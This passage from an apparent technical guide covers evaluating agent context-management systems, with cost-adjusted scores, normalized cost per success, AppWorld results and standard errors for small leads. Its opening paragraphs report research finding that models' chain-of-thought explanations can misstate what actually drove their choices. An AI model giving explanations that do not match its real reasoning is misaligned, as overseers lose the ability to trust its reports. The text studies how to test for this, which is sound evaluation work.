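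Checking whether a model mentions a hint is an imperfect test of whether it describes its reasoning honestly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can name a hint that didn't affect its reasoning. Its experiments used small and medium-sized models, but the objection applies more widely. Different ways of judging faithfulness also give different results. In *Lie to Me*, a Claude Sonnet model rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a method based mainly on matching patterns gave 82.6%.

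None of these experiments asked an agent to explain why it kept a page during a long task, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiments do show that a sensible explanation is weak evidence by itself. If the workshop agent says it chose a caterer because of the venue's rule, the tester can remove every copy of the rule and rerun the task. If the agent still makes the same choice about as often, the rule probably wasn't the reason.

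### Comparing whole systems

A team choosing between two complete systems needs to compare their costs as well as their success rates. The simplest fair comparison is to run both systems with the same tasks, model, tools and budget. The budget should include any extra models that summarize, select or check information. To find out which part of a system makes it perform better, the team can change one part at a time, as Wu and colleagues did with ContextWeaver's rule for choosing older steps.

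If the budgets can't be equal, the team can adjust the results for cost. Li and colleagues use two measures for CarryOn. The first is mostly about success:

S₀ = G / (1 + ½ T/T_F + ½ C/C_F)

S_α = αG + (1 − α)S₀

G is the percentage of tasks completed, T is the average number of tokens per task and C is the average number of model calls. T_F and C_F are the same averages for an agent that keeps its full history. Li and colleagues set α to 0.8, so a system that used almost no resources could score at most G, and one that used an extremely large amount would still score at least 0.8G.

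The second measure, normalized cost per success, is about resources:

NCS = ½ (C/s) / (C_F/s_F) + ½ (T/s) / (T_F/s_F)

C and T are totals over all tasks, including failed ones, and s is the number of tasks completed. A lower NCS is better, and the full-history agent always scores 1. With Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld, CarryOn made 3,098 calls and used 24.9 million tokens to complete 134 tasks. The full-history agent made 2,727 calls and used 27.6 million tokens to complete 73. Per completed task, CarryOn needed 62% as many calls and 49% as many tokens, which gives an NCS of 0.556.

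| AppWorld | Tasks completed, of 168 | S₀.₈ (higher is better) | NCS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, full history | 73 | 39.11 | 1.000 |
| Claude, SWE-Pruner | 133 | 70.57 | 0.652 |
| Claude, CarryOn | 134 | 71.71 | 0.556 |
| Qwen, full history | 110 | 58.93 | 1.000 |
| Qwen, SWE-Pruner | 115 | 59.24 | 1.970 |
| Qwen, CarryOn | 142 | 73.06 | 1.634 |

The measures can disagree. With Qwen, CarryOn has by far the best S₀.₈ but a worse NCS than the full history, because it completed more tasks but used more resources for each. The better measure to use depends on how much a failed task harms the user. A system that fails more often can also have a better NCS. On OfficeBench, Claude completed 55 tasks with only its five latest steps and 60 with its full history, yet the five-step version had the better NCS, at 0.751.

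Neither measure counts the tokens processed by local models, such as CarryOn's selector and SWE-Pruner's filter. These models are small, but CarryOn's selector runs before every action, so leaving it out somewhat understates how much computation CarryOn uses.

### How small a lead can be

CarryOn's lead over SWE-Pruner with Claude on AppWorld, 79.8% to 79.2%, is one task out of 168. The standard error of each percentage is

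√(0.798 × 0.202 / 168) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points, five times the size of the lead. With only one run per setting, another could easily reverse the order.

Because both systems attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task gives a more precise answer. CarryOn completed five more easy tasks and one more medium task, while SWE-Pruner completed five more hard ones. Their results must therefore have differed on at least 11 tasks, which puts the standard error of the difference at 2 points or more. CarryOn's lead of one task is still far too small to show that it is better. Its lower token use is a more substantial advantage, at 24.9 million compared with 33.7 million, although these figures don't count the work of the local models.

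With Qwen, CarryOn completed 27 more tasks than SWE-Pruner, a lead of 16 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for the difference, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Confirming a real lead of one point would take many more tasks. At success rates near 80%, each system would need to attempt about 12,800 independent tasks to reduce the standard error of the difference to half a point.

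### A short checklist

1. Define success before running anything, and save the state of the task so that every run starts from the same point.
2. Search for copies of the fact, including in the agent's own notes, and remove them together.
3. Compare the original context with one that lacks the item and one that has irrelevant text of equal length in its place.
4. Use attribution scores, later use and the agent's own explanation to choose which items to test.
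5. Include failed runs when labelling what was useful.
6. Give competing systems equal budgets, and count the work of every helper model.
7. Report the number of tasks, the number of runs and the standard error, and repeat any surprising result.
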